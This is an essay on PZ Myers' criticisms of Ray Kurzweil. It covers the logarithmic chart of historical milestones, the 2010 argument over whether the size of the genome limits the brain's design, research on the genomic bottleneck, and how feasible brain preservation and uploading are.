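# PZ Myers on Ray Kurzweil, brain uploading and artificial intelligence

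## Myers, Kurzweil and the dispute over exponential forecasts

PZ Myers is an American developmental biologist who teaches at the University of Minnesota Morris. He studied the nervous system of the zebrafish and examined its tissue under the electron microscope, and he later drew on this work to argue against brain uploading. He also writes the blog Pharyngula, named after a stage in the growth of vertebrate embryos. Readers knew it mainly for its attacks on creationism. The blog ran on the ScienceBlogs network and moved to Freethought Blogs in 2011.

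Myers also criticises Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. Kurzweil invented the first optical scanner that could read print in any typeface and used it to build a reading machine for the blind. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, acknowledges these achievements in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, an otherwise hostile article published by IEEE Spectrum in 2010. But Kurzweil is now better known for the Singularity, his term for the point when technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life. He dates it to 2045. The idea is popular among transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human limits, including death. Many of them also hope for uploading, in which a computer would simulate a particular person's brain closely enough for that person to go on existing in the machine.

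### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on a general claim about history, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) derives it from a feedback loop in which evolution uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so each stage arrives sooner than the last. The first cells took billions of years, the major steps of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Technology continues this process faster, because people use existing tools to make new ones. As a technology gets cheaper and more useful, people also invest more money in improving it, so the growth rate itself increases. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit, but Kurzweil expects another to replace it each time.

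His best evidence concerns computers. For 49 machines spread over the twentieth century, Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. From this he moves to something much larger and vaguer, the rate of "paradigm shifts", or changes in basic technical approach. That rate, he says, doubles every decade, and the twenty-first century will therefore contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. (Ten years at twice that pace, ten at four times, and so on for ten decades, comes to 20,460.)

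In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected supercomputers to have enough capacity to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and software models of that intelligence to exist by the mid-2020s. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart, by the end of the 2020s. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him making a stronger forecast, that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human ...". It also quotes him as expecting a billionfold increase in effective intelligence by 2045, once people have merged with their machines.

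AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, has reconstructed how Kurzweil arrived at 2045. Its *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces the date largely to an extrapolation of hardware prices, combined with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. This matters for judging his critics, because the date does not come from the chart that Myers attacked. Kurzweil uses that chart in his book to persuade the reader that acceleration runs through the whole history of life.

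### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

The chart plots about two dozen events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the number of years by ten. Kurzweil puts the gap between the origin of life and cells at two billion years, and the gap between the personal computer and the World Wide Web at fourteen years. The points fall close to a straight line, which he reads as continual acceleration, "with biological evolution leading directly to human-directed development".

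Kurzweil's biological milestones include the mammals, the primates, the superfamily of the apes, the family Hominidae, the genus *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*. In a reply on Pharyngula, quoted in the blog post *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), Myers pointed out that anyone could draw up the same kind of list for cattle, and that cows would then keep pace with our ancestors through the first few billion years of the chart. He asked, "Were they on course to the Singularity? Are they still?"

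The joke works because biologists classify animals in nested groups. Each of Kurzweil's groups sits inside the previous one, and a group cannot be older than the one that contains it. Tracing any living species outwards through its genus, family and class gives a series of dates that crowds towards the present. For a cow, the series runs through the even-toed ungulates, the ruminants, the family Bovidae and the genus *Bos*. Choosing a species first and then looking back along its ancestry is enough to produce this pattern, even if nothing accelerates.

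The same thing happens with lists unrelated to taxonomy. Suppose an equally notable event took place every ten years for the past million years, giving 100,000 events at a constant rate. Now suppose a writer wants a short list that covers the whole period and still includes something recent, and so keeps one event for each power of ten.

| Event kept (years ago) | Years until the next event kept |
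|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 10 | (end of list) |

These points form an exact straight line on Kurzweil's axes, and the gaps shrink ten-thousandfold from top to bottom, though the history behind them never sped up. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), another blog post, works through a version of the general rule. If each event is *r* times as old as the next, an event of age *t* has a gap of *t* − *t*/*r*, or *t*(1 − 1/*r*). The gap is then a fixed fraction of the age (nine tenths in the table), which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

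Real lists are less regular than this, but the geometry of the plot biases them in the same direction. Each gap must end before the present, so it can't be longer than the age of the event that opens it. A point can fall far below the line only if two listed events are close together in the distant past, and list makers tend to merge such events. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* gives the example of a writer in 1600, who would have found as many earth-shaking events in the previous century as we find in the twentieth. A writer today groups most of those earlier events under "the Reformation" but lists radio, television, powered flight and the transistor separately.

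History may still have accelerated. The same post suggests that population growth alone could explain faster invention over the last two thousand years, since more people have more ideas, but it leaves open how much of the pattern comes from growth and how much from selection. The cow example shows that the chart would look much the same whether or not history had accelerated, which makes it very weak evidence for a law. The example is limited because cattle have no counterpart to writing, printing or the computer, and Kurzweil could fairly say that this is where our line of descent parted from theirs. But his argument would then depend on roughly the last ten thousand years, and the billions of years before them would add little support.

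Kurzweil had an answer to the charge of picking his points. In the book he combined fifteen lists of key events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", and the line came out thicker but still straight. Kurzweil (2006), who by then counted fourteen lists, stressed that their compilers were not trying to prove or disprove his point. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks he cheated, but it doesn't address the selection effect. The compilers were all looking back from roughly the same date, with the same interest in how their own species and century came about, so combining their lists doesn't remove the bias they share. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2011) was harsher. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, he called the milestones an arbitrary assemblage, noting that one version of the chart puts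 the Milky Way, the first flowering plants and rock art on a single line, and that Sagan had meant the calendar as a metaphor.

### Extending the line

Kevin Drum, a political blogger for the *Washington Monthly*, raised a different problem in 2005, though he was a sympathiser who already believed that machines would match human intelligence. In *The Singularity*, he pointed out that the chart stops about thirty years before the book appeared. He extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that inventions on the scale of agriculture or the telephone should have been arriving about a week apart.

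Kurzweil replied by email that "it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot". He said such a plot can only show that something accelerated in the past, and cannot be extended into the future because its time axis counts back from the present. A projection, he added, should use an ordinary time axis and include a check that the trend will not run into physical limits. He is right about the mathematics, since a logarithmic axis never reaches zero, but Drum had only filled in three decades that had already passed, and the pattern visibly failed there. Kurzweil's reply also undermines the chart's title, "Countdown to Singularity", because a plot that cannot be extended into the future cannot show when a singularity will happen.

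In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly took Drum's version further. He pointed out that someone who drew the chart in 1800 would have seen the line heading for 1800. The same is true of the table above. A writer living a thousand years earlier in that steady history, and choosing events by the same rule, would get the same line pointing at his own day. Kelly adds that an ordinary exponential curve has no special point either, because the last stretch looks nearly vertical wherever you stop drawing it. This rules out reading a date off the shape of a curve, but not calculating one from a threshold, such as the year in which $1,000 buys a stated amount of computing. Kurzweil's 2045 is a date calculated from a threshold.

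Another oddity is that the line shows hyperbolic rather than exponential growth. In hyperbolic growth, the gaps between events shrink in proportion to the time left before a fixed date, and the rate of events becomes infinite at that date. Exponential growth stays finite forever. On Kurzweil's axes, the fixed date is the present. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, an article in the *Journal of Big History*, accepts the curve as a real hyperbola and examines what date it implies for the next great threshold in history. However, an equation fitted to these lists reflects the list makers' habits as well as the history, and the fit cannot separate the two.

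### Exponential growth from what baseline?

In August 2010 Myers and Kurzweil clashed over whether scientists could soon reverse-engineer the brain, meaning understand how it works well enough to reproduce its principles of operation in software. Much of the exchange concerned what the genome can reveal about the brain, but in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* Myers also raised a separate objection to Kurzweil's forecast. Kurzweil had complained that Myers misreported his timescale as one decade when he had said two. Myers answered that the number made no difference, because Kurzweil had given no reason for it. "Why not say 5 years? Why not 50?" he asked. He objected that Kurzweil had offered no baseline, no measure of how much anyone knows about the brain or still needs to know, and no rate at which that knowledge grows.

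Myers illustrated this with a penny in the bank, which will not become a million dollars in twenty years merely because interest compounds. The time needed to reach a target is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, which depends on the ratio of the target to the starting amount. A million dollars is 100 million pennies, so the penny must double between 26 and 27 times, or about once every nine months, to get there in twenty years. At 5 percent interest, money takes about fourteen years to double, and the penny would be worth less than three cents after twenty years. Growth is exponential in both cases, so knowing that it is exponential is not enough to predict when the penny will become a million dollars.

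Kurzweil can supply all the numbers for a forecast of computing power. According to Washington Monthly's summary of his position in 2005, a $1,000 computer could match an insect's brain, would need to be about a billion times more powerful to match a human one, and would get there in about twenty years. A billionfold increase is thirty doublings, so twenty years allows eight months for each. That is faster than the yearly doubling Kurzweil had reported, so the forecast needs the doubling time to keep shrinking. Both that assumption and the estimate for the human brain are open to doubt, but they are specific enough to dispute. Researchers can similarly track AI performance by giving successive systems the same tasks and plotting the scores by date, although no score converts neatly into "human-level".

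Measured trends can also stop. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* argues that Kurzweil chose his examples selectively and left out the many technologies that broke his law. One trend he did plot, microprocessor clock speed, levelled off around the time the book came out, although computing per dollar kept improving by other means. A wider law of "technological change" is harder to defend because, as Pigliucci objected, nobody has a single scale for measuring it.

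Myers' objection is strongest when applied to understanding of the brain. Kurzweil did offer a rough baseline, writing in 2005 that researchers had models of "a couple dozen" of the brain's several hundred regions and that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. If "several hundred" means three hundred, fewer than four doublings in the number of modelled regions would cover them all. But a region counts as modelled whether the model captures most of what it does or very little, and researchers still have to work out what the extra data from a sharper scan mean. Understanding has no agreed unit, so no one can calculate its doubling time. Myers had no number for his forecast either when he wrote that several decades of research had "only scratched the surface" and that he saw a long, hard slog ahead. His guess may be better informed than Kurzweil's, because he had worked on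 nervous systems.

### The forecasts so far

Myers also accused Kurzweil of choosing dates so far off that nobody would remember to check them. This was unfair, because Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made specific claims about 2009 and 2019, and people did check them.

Kurzweil was the first to check his predictions for 2009. In January 2010, IEEE Spectrum reports, he counted 108 of them and judged 89 entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct" (due within a few years), 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 wrong. The first two groups make up 94 percent of the total. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that he also gave a figure of 86 percent that year. Rennie objected to how Kurzweil graded the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009 and insisted that they were, though market analysts then expected them to reach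 only a quarter of the memory market by 2015. He also counted displays built into eyeglasses as a success because some existed, and said he had never claimed they would be common.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who writes on the website LessWrong, organised the main independent assessments of Kurzweil's predictions. His assessors' verdicts on the predictions for 2009 were split about evenly between right and wrong. For 2019, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, he divided the predictions into 105 statements and had 34 volunteers grade them. About half of their verdicts were "false" and another 15 percent "weakly false", while 12 percent were "true" and 12 percent "weakly true". Claims about virtual reality did especially badly. Armstrong nonetheless thought that most people writing in 1999 would have done worse.

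Kurzweil grades his predictions more favorably than others do, partly because the two sides read them differently. *Assessing Kurzweil* notes that they divide the text into predictions differently, and that "X is Y" can mean either that X is usually Y or that it is Y at least once. The "at least once" reading makes many predictions correct, but only by making them claim almost nothing. It is also an odd standard for Kurzweil to need, since he says he took up forecasting because inventors so often fail through bad timing.

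As of late 2026, the forecast for 2029 looks far better than this record would suggest. Language models hold written conversations that pass for human, write large programs and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. The 2005 version of the prediction, that a machine would pass the Turing test, has a good chance of coming true on time, and Myers' question of why anyone should prefer that date to another is now a weaker objection. "Everything that any human being can do" is a much higher bar, since AI systems still fail at a good deal of ordinary paid work and the phrase also covers physical skills. Kurzweil expected researchers to reach human-level AI by reverse-engineering the brain, and in 2005 he promised a detailed understanding of all its regions within two decades. That deadline has passed without such an understanding, and AI systems have instead advanced by training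 on enormous quantities of text.

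## The 2010 exchange over the genome and the brain

Kurzweil spoke on 14 August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people interested in advanced AI. Myers did not hear the talk and relied on Ganapati's *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, a Wired story that Gizmodo also ran. It reported Kurzweil as saying that the brain "may be only a decade away" from being reverse-engineered, but he had said two decades. A later copy of the story, Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010), gives the correct figure. A blog post, *Complexity of Intelligence* (2010), traces the one-decade figure to Henry Markram, head of the Blue Brain simulation project, whose forecast Kurzweil had mentioned.

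Myers cared less about the date than about another line in the story, "The design of the brain is in the genome". Kurzweil had estimated from this that about a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain, and Terry Sejnowski, who runs a computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed with him. Myers replied on 17 August with *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, which called the premise "utterly false" and Kurzweil a kook. He thought Kurzweil planned to derive a working brain from a DNA sequence.

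Kurzweil had no such plan. Ganapati also quoted him as saying the aim was to understand how the brain works and "not necessarily to build a grand simulation", and reported his view that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it. Still, a reader who saw "a million lines of code" and "simulate the human brain" in the same sentence could easily have made Myers' mistake.

### A million lines of code

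Each position in DNA holds one of four bases, so recording it takes two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, which is 750 million bytes. Kurzweil rounded this up to 800 million. Much of the genome is repetitive, and he estimated that lossless compression, which allows exact recovery of the original, would shrink it to 50 million bytes. He attributed half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain and converted it to a million lines of code at 25 bytes a line.

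The first steps hold up. One critic, in Weird Things' *whoops, ray manages to do it again…* (2010), had disputed the size of the file but conceded a week after Myers' post that he had missed the two-bit encoding. The later steps are weaker. Kurzweil's earlier reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, had put the compressed genome at 23 million bytes, less than half the 2010 figure. Attributing half the genome to the brain is a guess, since brain cells share most of their basic machinery with other cells. Kurzweil also compared compressed DNA with uncompressed code. Source code compresses well too, so 25 million compressed bytes would probably unpack into several million lines. But he was arguing against people who expected trillions of lines, and these errors are too small to support their estimate.

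Myers also made a small mistake. He wrote that Kurzweil's method would reduce RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, to about 12 bytes, and FABP7, which has 132, to 8. He seems to have counted one byte per amino acid and divided by 16, the ratio of 800 million to 50 million. DNA uses three bases for each amino acid, so RHEB takes 552 bases, or 138 bytes, and dividing by 16 leaves about 9. Dividing by 16 is also doubtful, because the compression comes mostly from repeated sequences such as Alu, which appears hundreds of thousands of times, and a gene that occurs once would keep most of its bytes.

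### Myers' argument from development

None of this affects Myers' main point that those bytes specify the order of the amino acids but very little about what the protein does. RHEB helps a cell match its growth to the nutrients available. It activates one group of proteins, mTORC1, which starts protein production, and inhibits a second group, mTORC2. Biologists learned this by altering one protein and measuring the effects on the others.

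His other example, FABP7, is active in radial glia, cells that produce neurons in the developing brain and guide them into place. Researchers found that radial glia in mice cannot make the protein without a particular stretch of DNA near the gene. Mice that lacked two receptors in the Notch signalling system made much less of it in the forebrain. To know what FABP7 does, a biologist has to know which cell it is in and what signals that cell is receiving.

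Myers concluded, "The genome is not the program; it's the data." He said the program is the organism's development, in which cells respond to one another and their surroundings and use the genome as they go. Getting from the sequence to a brain would require simulating that whole process.

This is a strong objection to the plan Myers thought Kurzweil had, but a much weaker one to reverse-engineering in general. Myers also claimed that nobody could simulate a whole brain without knowing "precisely and in complete detail" how RHEB works, and the history of neuroscience suggests otherwise. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an accurate mathematical model of the nerve impulse in 1952, long before anyone had identified the proteins that produce it. A model can often leave out the lower levels once someone has measured their combined effect.

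### Kurzweil's reply and the processor analogy

Kurzweil replied within days. In the excerpt quoted in Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers*, he said he had never proposed using the genome to reverse-engineer the brain. That work would draw on molecular studies of single neurons, scans of their connections and research on how clusters of neurons function. He had brought up the genome only to show that the brain's design is simpler than some people think, because the genome limits how much information the brain can hold before it interacts with its environment.

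He added that the brain's structure is repetitive. The cerebellum, which helps with skills such as catching a ball, contains a module of four types of neuron that recurs about ten billion times. The cortex has a more complicated module that recurs about a billion times. Describing one module and the rule for copying it takes far less space than describing every copy.

Myers answered on 21 August. He agreed that the cortex is built from similar elements, but said that each of its pyramidal neurons is "as unique as a snowflake" and that the differences matter. He also complained that Kurzweil had not explained how anyone would reverse-engineer the brain. This was a little unfair, because Kurzweil had at least listed some methods, and they overlap with the physiology, molecular biology, genetics and developmental biology that Myers himself recommended.

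Myers also compared the genome to a computer processor. He argued that counting the transistors in an Intel chip doesn't show how much information it takes to make Microsoft Word, and that a perfect emulator of the chip would not include the game *Halo: Reach*. The comparison works for what a brain learns, since knowing a brain's design doesn't tell you what its owner remembers. But Kurzweil had already excluded learning. His claim was about the brain's initial design, which corresponds to the chip, and the information in a complete description of a chip does limit how complex the chip is.

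A better analogy, from a commenter on Slashdot, is the file for a web page. The file can be tiny because it only names the images that the browser has to fetch from elsewhere, so its size does not show how large they are. If the genome likewise relies on information from outside, its length does not limit the complexity of the brain.

### What the size of the genome limits

Information theory offers a way to sort this out. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any complete set of instructions for making the object, however roundabout, gives an upper limit. For a newborn's brain the limit looks like this:

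*K*(brain) ≤ *G* + *D* + *E* + *N*

*G* is the compressed genome, *D* describes the chemistry and cell machinery that turn DNA into tissue, *E* is information from the surroundings, and *N* records chance events during development. Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes covers only *G*.

Myers argued that development keeps adding information to the "seed", so measuring the seed can't limit the result. This is true of information that comes from outside or from chance, but not of the processing itself. Intricate results do not always need long instructions. For example, a short program can print the digits of pi forever, and although they look random, their complexity never exceeds the combined length of the program and the number specifying how many digits to print.

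Kurzweil can mostly ignore *N*, because a builder who wants a working brain needn't reproduce the accidents that make identical twins differ, though this wouldn't hold for copying a particular person's brain. *E* is harder to dismiss. In The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella objected that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, binocular vision needs both eyes, and the movement system needs practice against gravity. He is right about the biology, but almost any ordinary childhood supplies these things. A builder could also supply them by letting the system see, move and listen, without writing them into its code.

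That leaves *D*, the weakest point in Kurzweil's argument. A commenter in MetaFilter's *Kurzweil vs. Myers* (2010) joked that the code might be a million lines long but the machine to run it would be "a real bitch". Programs are short when the processor has many complex operations built in, as living cells do. Cells fold proteins, copy themselves and grow towards chemical signals without extra instructions from DNA. Kurzweil's defenders can reply that the genome also contains the genes for most of this machinery, so *G* already covers part of *D*. But *G* doesn't cover the physics and chemistry, which a computer would have to simulate or replace.

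*Complexity of Intelligence* gets around this by changing the goal. It concedes that a simulation of the brain would probably need more than 50 million bytes but argues that an equally intelligent program would not. DNA has an obvious advantage at making proteins, because chemistry does that for it, but the post argues that there is no reason to expect a similar advantage at producing intelligence. This is plausible but unproven. Evolution could only build intelligence out of things that cells do easily, such as strengthening a connection after use, and nobody knows how much code it would take to replace all of these processes. The genome's size is decent evidence that the brain's design is compact, but it does not establish an upper limit of 50 million bytes.

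Even a firm limit on the program's size would not determine the computing resources needed to run it. Ganapati cites an estimate by the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha that simulating the human brain would take at least 3.2 petabytes of memory, which is 128 million times Kurzweil's 25 million bytes.

It also wouldn't show how long it takes to find the program. There are 2 to the power of 200 million possible files of 25 million bytes, a number with about 60 million digits. Knowing that one of them contains the design of a brain doesn't help anyone pick it out. Kurzweil was forecasting how soon researchers would understand the brain, and the genome calculation gives almost no support to any particular date.

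### The genomic bottleneck

Neuroscientists have since studied the gap between genome and brain. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) estimates how much information a full wiring diagram would need, assuming 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each. Picking one target out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so the whole diagram takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome could list every connection. A mammal's genome has to supply rules for wiring instead, a restriction Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck".

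Kurzweil had already made much the same point in his reply to Lanier on Edge. He estimated that the wiring data came to a million times the information in the genome, and explained that the genome specifies processes that start with randomness and then organise themselves. He and Myers agreed that the genome contains no wiring diagram, but disagreed about whether the genome's size was still informative.

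Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a short set of rules could produce a much larger network that works from the start. They trained an ordinary neural network with about 600,000 adjustable values to recognise handwritten digits with about 98 percent accuracy. A second network, with about 2,000 values, served as the genome. It took the labels of any two neurons in the large network and calculated how strongly to connect them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network, fitted the small one to its connections, and rebuilt the large one from the small one.

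The resulting large network, built from a description 322 times smaller, identified 94 percent of digits correctly before any further training. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was still 79 percent. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, accuracy fell to chance, so the small network had encoded the arrangement of the connections as well as their typical sizes. The result was similar on a harder task, sorting colour photographs into ten categories. The compressed version started at 76 percent accuracy, compared with 89 percent for the fully trained network and 10 percent for random guessing.

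This supports Kurzweil's claim that a short description can produce a large and capable circuit, though the compression is still hundreds of times less than a human genome would need. It also supports the objection about discovery, because Shuvaev and colleagues could find the small network only by repeatedly training the large one, which already required thousands of labelled examples. The short description was also less useful than they had hoped, since a genome fitted to digits slightly slowed learning when they switched to pictures of clothing. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) tried a similar method on two other tasks and again found heavily compressed networks that performed as well as directly trained ones.

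Biologists have also moved away from the metaphors that Kurzweil and Myers used. In *The Genomic Code* (2024), the geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the computer scientist Nick Cheney object to both "blueprint" and "program". Parts of a blueprint match parts of the finished object, and a program suggests explicit steps carried out in order, but the genome has neither property. They instead compare the genome to the compressed layer of a generative model, an AI system that learns the general features of, say, horses and then produces new pictures of them. The embryo's cells act as the decoder that expands the compressed information, but unlike an AI system's decoder, they have to build themselves as they do so.

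On this account, Myers was right that the sequence means little without the cells that read it, but the genome is more than passive data because it shapes how those cells behave. Mitchell and Cheney list as an open question how much the self-organising physics of cells contributes by itself. Nobody has measured this contribution, which is *D* in the inequality above.

### Myers' prediction about proteins

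Myers ended his first post by predicting that in 2020 nobody would yet be able to enter an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get back "a complete description of all of its functions". He was right, although researchers made a breakthrough on a closely related problem that year.

Myers had complained that scientists could not even predict how a protein folds, which he called "an essential first step". In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It learned from known structures and from comparisons between related sequences, and did not simulate the folding. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended the method to proteins bound to one another, to DNA or to small molecules.

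A protein's shape is a good clue to its function. A model of RHEB can show which molecules it might bind, but not when a cell makes RHEB, how much it makes, or what happens to the cell's growth if it makes twice as much. Researchers also have programs that predict function directly, mostly by learning from proteins that laboratories have already studied. By 2025 these programs were useful for suggesting a protein's broad chemical role but weaker at identifying its role in the organism. They produce a list of likely functions for biologists to test, which is still well short of the complete description Myers asked for.

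Myers had set a test that was very unlikely to be passed, though. Even after decades of experiments, biologists don't have a complete description of RHEB's functions, and Kurzweil had never predicted that a computer would produce one. AlphaFold's success also weakens part of Myers' wider argument. He assumed that getting from sequence to structure to function meant working through the underlying biology step by step, but AlphaFold provides a shortcut for one of the hardest steps, predicting structure from sequence.

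### Reception

The quarrel spread quickly to other sites. Gizmodo reprinted Myers' post with a note that, "Personal attacks aside", he made some strong points. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010) drew 830 comments, and the site's item on Kurzweil's reply drew 238. Many readers sympathetic to Kurzweil thought Myers had attacked a journalist's summary and then failed to admit it. Others said Myers had misunderstood information theory but trusted him, as a developmental biologist, on how much remained unknown about the brain.

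Novella agreed with Kurzweil that some technologies improve exponentially and that researchers would eventually reverse-engineer the brain, and he thought Myers too harsh. But he distinguished problems that stay equally hard from problems that get harder as researchers make progress. The last tenth of the human genome was about as difficult to sequence as the first, so faster machines allowed researchers to finish early. Speech recognition had improved quickly and then stalled, and he expected progress in understanding the brain to be more like that. Deep learning has since made speech recognition very accurate, so the stall he cited turned out to be temporary.

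Novella sided with Myers on the brain itself. He argued that Kurzweil's repeated modules each connect to the rest of the brain in their own way, and that the regions researchers understood best, such as the primary visual cortex, had the simplest layout. He also noted that Kurzweil had promised only to understand the brain's "basic" principles, which is vague enough for someone to claim success at any time.

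*Complexity of Intelligence* called the contest a draw, judging Myers right about simulating brains and Kurzweil roughly right about building something as intelligent. Later scientific work discussed the same numbers but not the dispute. Zador cites Kurzweil's book only as a source for the idea of the singularity.

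## Brain uploading and cryonics

In 2010 Myers and Kurzweil argued about the design that all human brains share. Uploading is a harder problem, because the computer must also reproduce whatever makes one person's brain different from everyone else's. Myers knew the first steps of the usual proposal for uploading from his work on zebrafish.

### Slice, scan and simulate

*Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) sets out the proposal in detail. Anders Sandberg, who trained as a neuroscientist, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote it after a workshop at Oxford. In their main scenario, technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron, finds the synapses where neurons connect, and estimates how each one behaves. Finally, a computer calculates from moment to moment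 how activity spreads through this network, which is linked to a simulated body and surroundings.

Scanning a human brain would yield more than 10²¹ image points. Sandberg and Bostrom imagined a thousand cutting machines working for three and a half years, followed by a thousand microscopes with a thousand beams each. If only a tenth of the tissue needed the finest resolution, the microscopes would finish in just under four years.

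No one knows how much detail the simulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from rough functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. Most people at the workshop expected to need a level between 4, which covers the firing of individual neurons and the changing state of their synapses, and 6, which adds ion channels, electrical currents and the concentrations of important chemicals. All of this assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that a simulation can work at one level and ignore the finer detail below it. A program that imitates an old games console can copy the console's bits and ignore the exact voltages in its transistors, because small changes in voltage don't alter the bits. Turbulent water has no such level, since the smallest eddies affect the largest. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains are more like the console and accept that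 emulation would be infeasible otherwise.

### Can anyone preserve a brain well enough?

In July 2012 the blogger Chris Hallquist recommended the roadmap and briefly summarised it. Myers replied that slicing and scanning would never produce a sufficiently accurate simulation. His first objection concerned fixation. Strong aldehydes take hundreds of milliseconds to fix even a small specimen, and the cells deteriorate in the meantime. A faster method slams the tissue against a block cooled with liquid helium, freezing it in about a tenth of a millisecond, but it preserves tissue excellently only within 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) of the surface. By 20 microns, ice crystals have disrupted the tissue. At best, he wrote, this would save the outermost layer of cells in a human brain.

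He also objected that fixatives alter the chemistry they are supposed to preserve. He thought a scan would have to record rare molecules in each synapse, the chemical marks on the DNA in every nucleus, molecules in transit, and the ion concentration in every compartment. In his view, no fixative preserved all of this and no scanner could read it.

Researchers have since largely solved the problem of preserving deep tissue. Rapid freezing fails there because heat has to escape through the surface, which gives ice time to form. Robert McIntyre and Greg Fahy avoided this with aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. They pumped glutaraldehyde, a fixative, through the blood vessels of anaesthetised animals. Nearly every neuron lies close to a capillary, so the chemical reached the whole brain and locked its proteins in place. They then slowly pumped in a concentrated antifreeze and cooled the brain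 to about −135°C, turning it into a glassy solid without forming ice.

The Brain Preservation Foundation, a nonprofit, offered prizes for preserving a whole mammal brain well enough that its connections could be traced under an electron microscope. Shermer's *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* reports that McIntyre and Fahy won the first prize in January 2016 with a rabbit brain. Their method won the final prize in 2018 with a pig brain. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who leads the foundation, had already argued that the method should end the claim that preservation turns brains to "mush". In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article* (2015), he wrote that the remaining question was whether a map of connections is enough to restore a mind.

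This answers Myers's objection about depth well, but not his objection about chemistry. Glutaraldehyde takes minutes to spread through a large brain, and it bonds to the proteins whose natural state he wanted to record. The animals were also alive when the process began. In someone who has already died, clots and swelling can block the vessels that carry the fixative.

Some of the lost information may not matter. Sandberg and Bostrom expected scanning to erase ongoing electrical activity and thought the emulated person would forget the period just before the scan. They pointed to people who had recovered from comas, or from near-drowning in water cold enough to stop brain activity. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist who favours brain preservation, notes in *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* (2026) that surgeons sometimes cool patients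 below 20°C until heart and brain activity stop. These patients wake up with their memories, so long-term memory can't depend on unbroken activity. But their synapses keep all their proteins throughout the operation, so their recovery doesn't show that a map of the wiring would be enough.

### Could an emulation run faster than a brain?

Hallquist's post also quoted a paper on advanced AI that said nerve signals travel at no more than 75 metres per second, whereas a software mind could move to faster hardware. Myers thought this was ridiculous. Some neurons respond to tiny differences in when signals arrive, synapses tire and recover, and different nerve fibres conduct at different speeds. He didn't see how anyone could increase the clock speed without disrupting all these processes.

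But the timing of signals within a simulation doesn't depend on how fast the computer runs it. If the simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, two signals that reach a neuron one millisecond apart will arrive ten steps apart on any computer. A faster computer just finishes those steps sooner. The same is true of every other delay in the model. Neuroscientists already rely on this when their simulations run slowly. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a simulation of 22 million neurons that took 5,942 seconds to calculate one second of activity, without upsetting the timing between its neurons.

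When commenters pointed this out, Myers answered that brains also depend on hormones, bodies and sensation. He said that without a sped-up "model of the whole universe", the result would be a fast brain in a sensory deprivation tank. This is a better objection, and Sandberg and Bostrom had anticipated it. They cite evidence that people deprived of sensation develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days, which is one reason their plan includes a simulated body and environment. The simulation doesn't have to cover the whole universe, and they thought the graphics and physics software in existing games might be enough for early tests.

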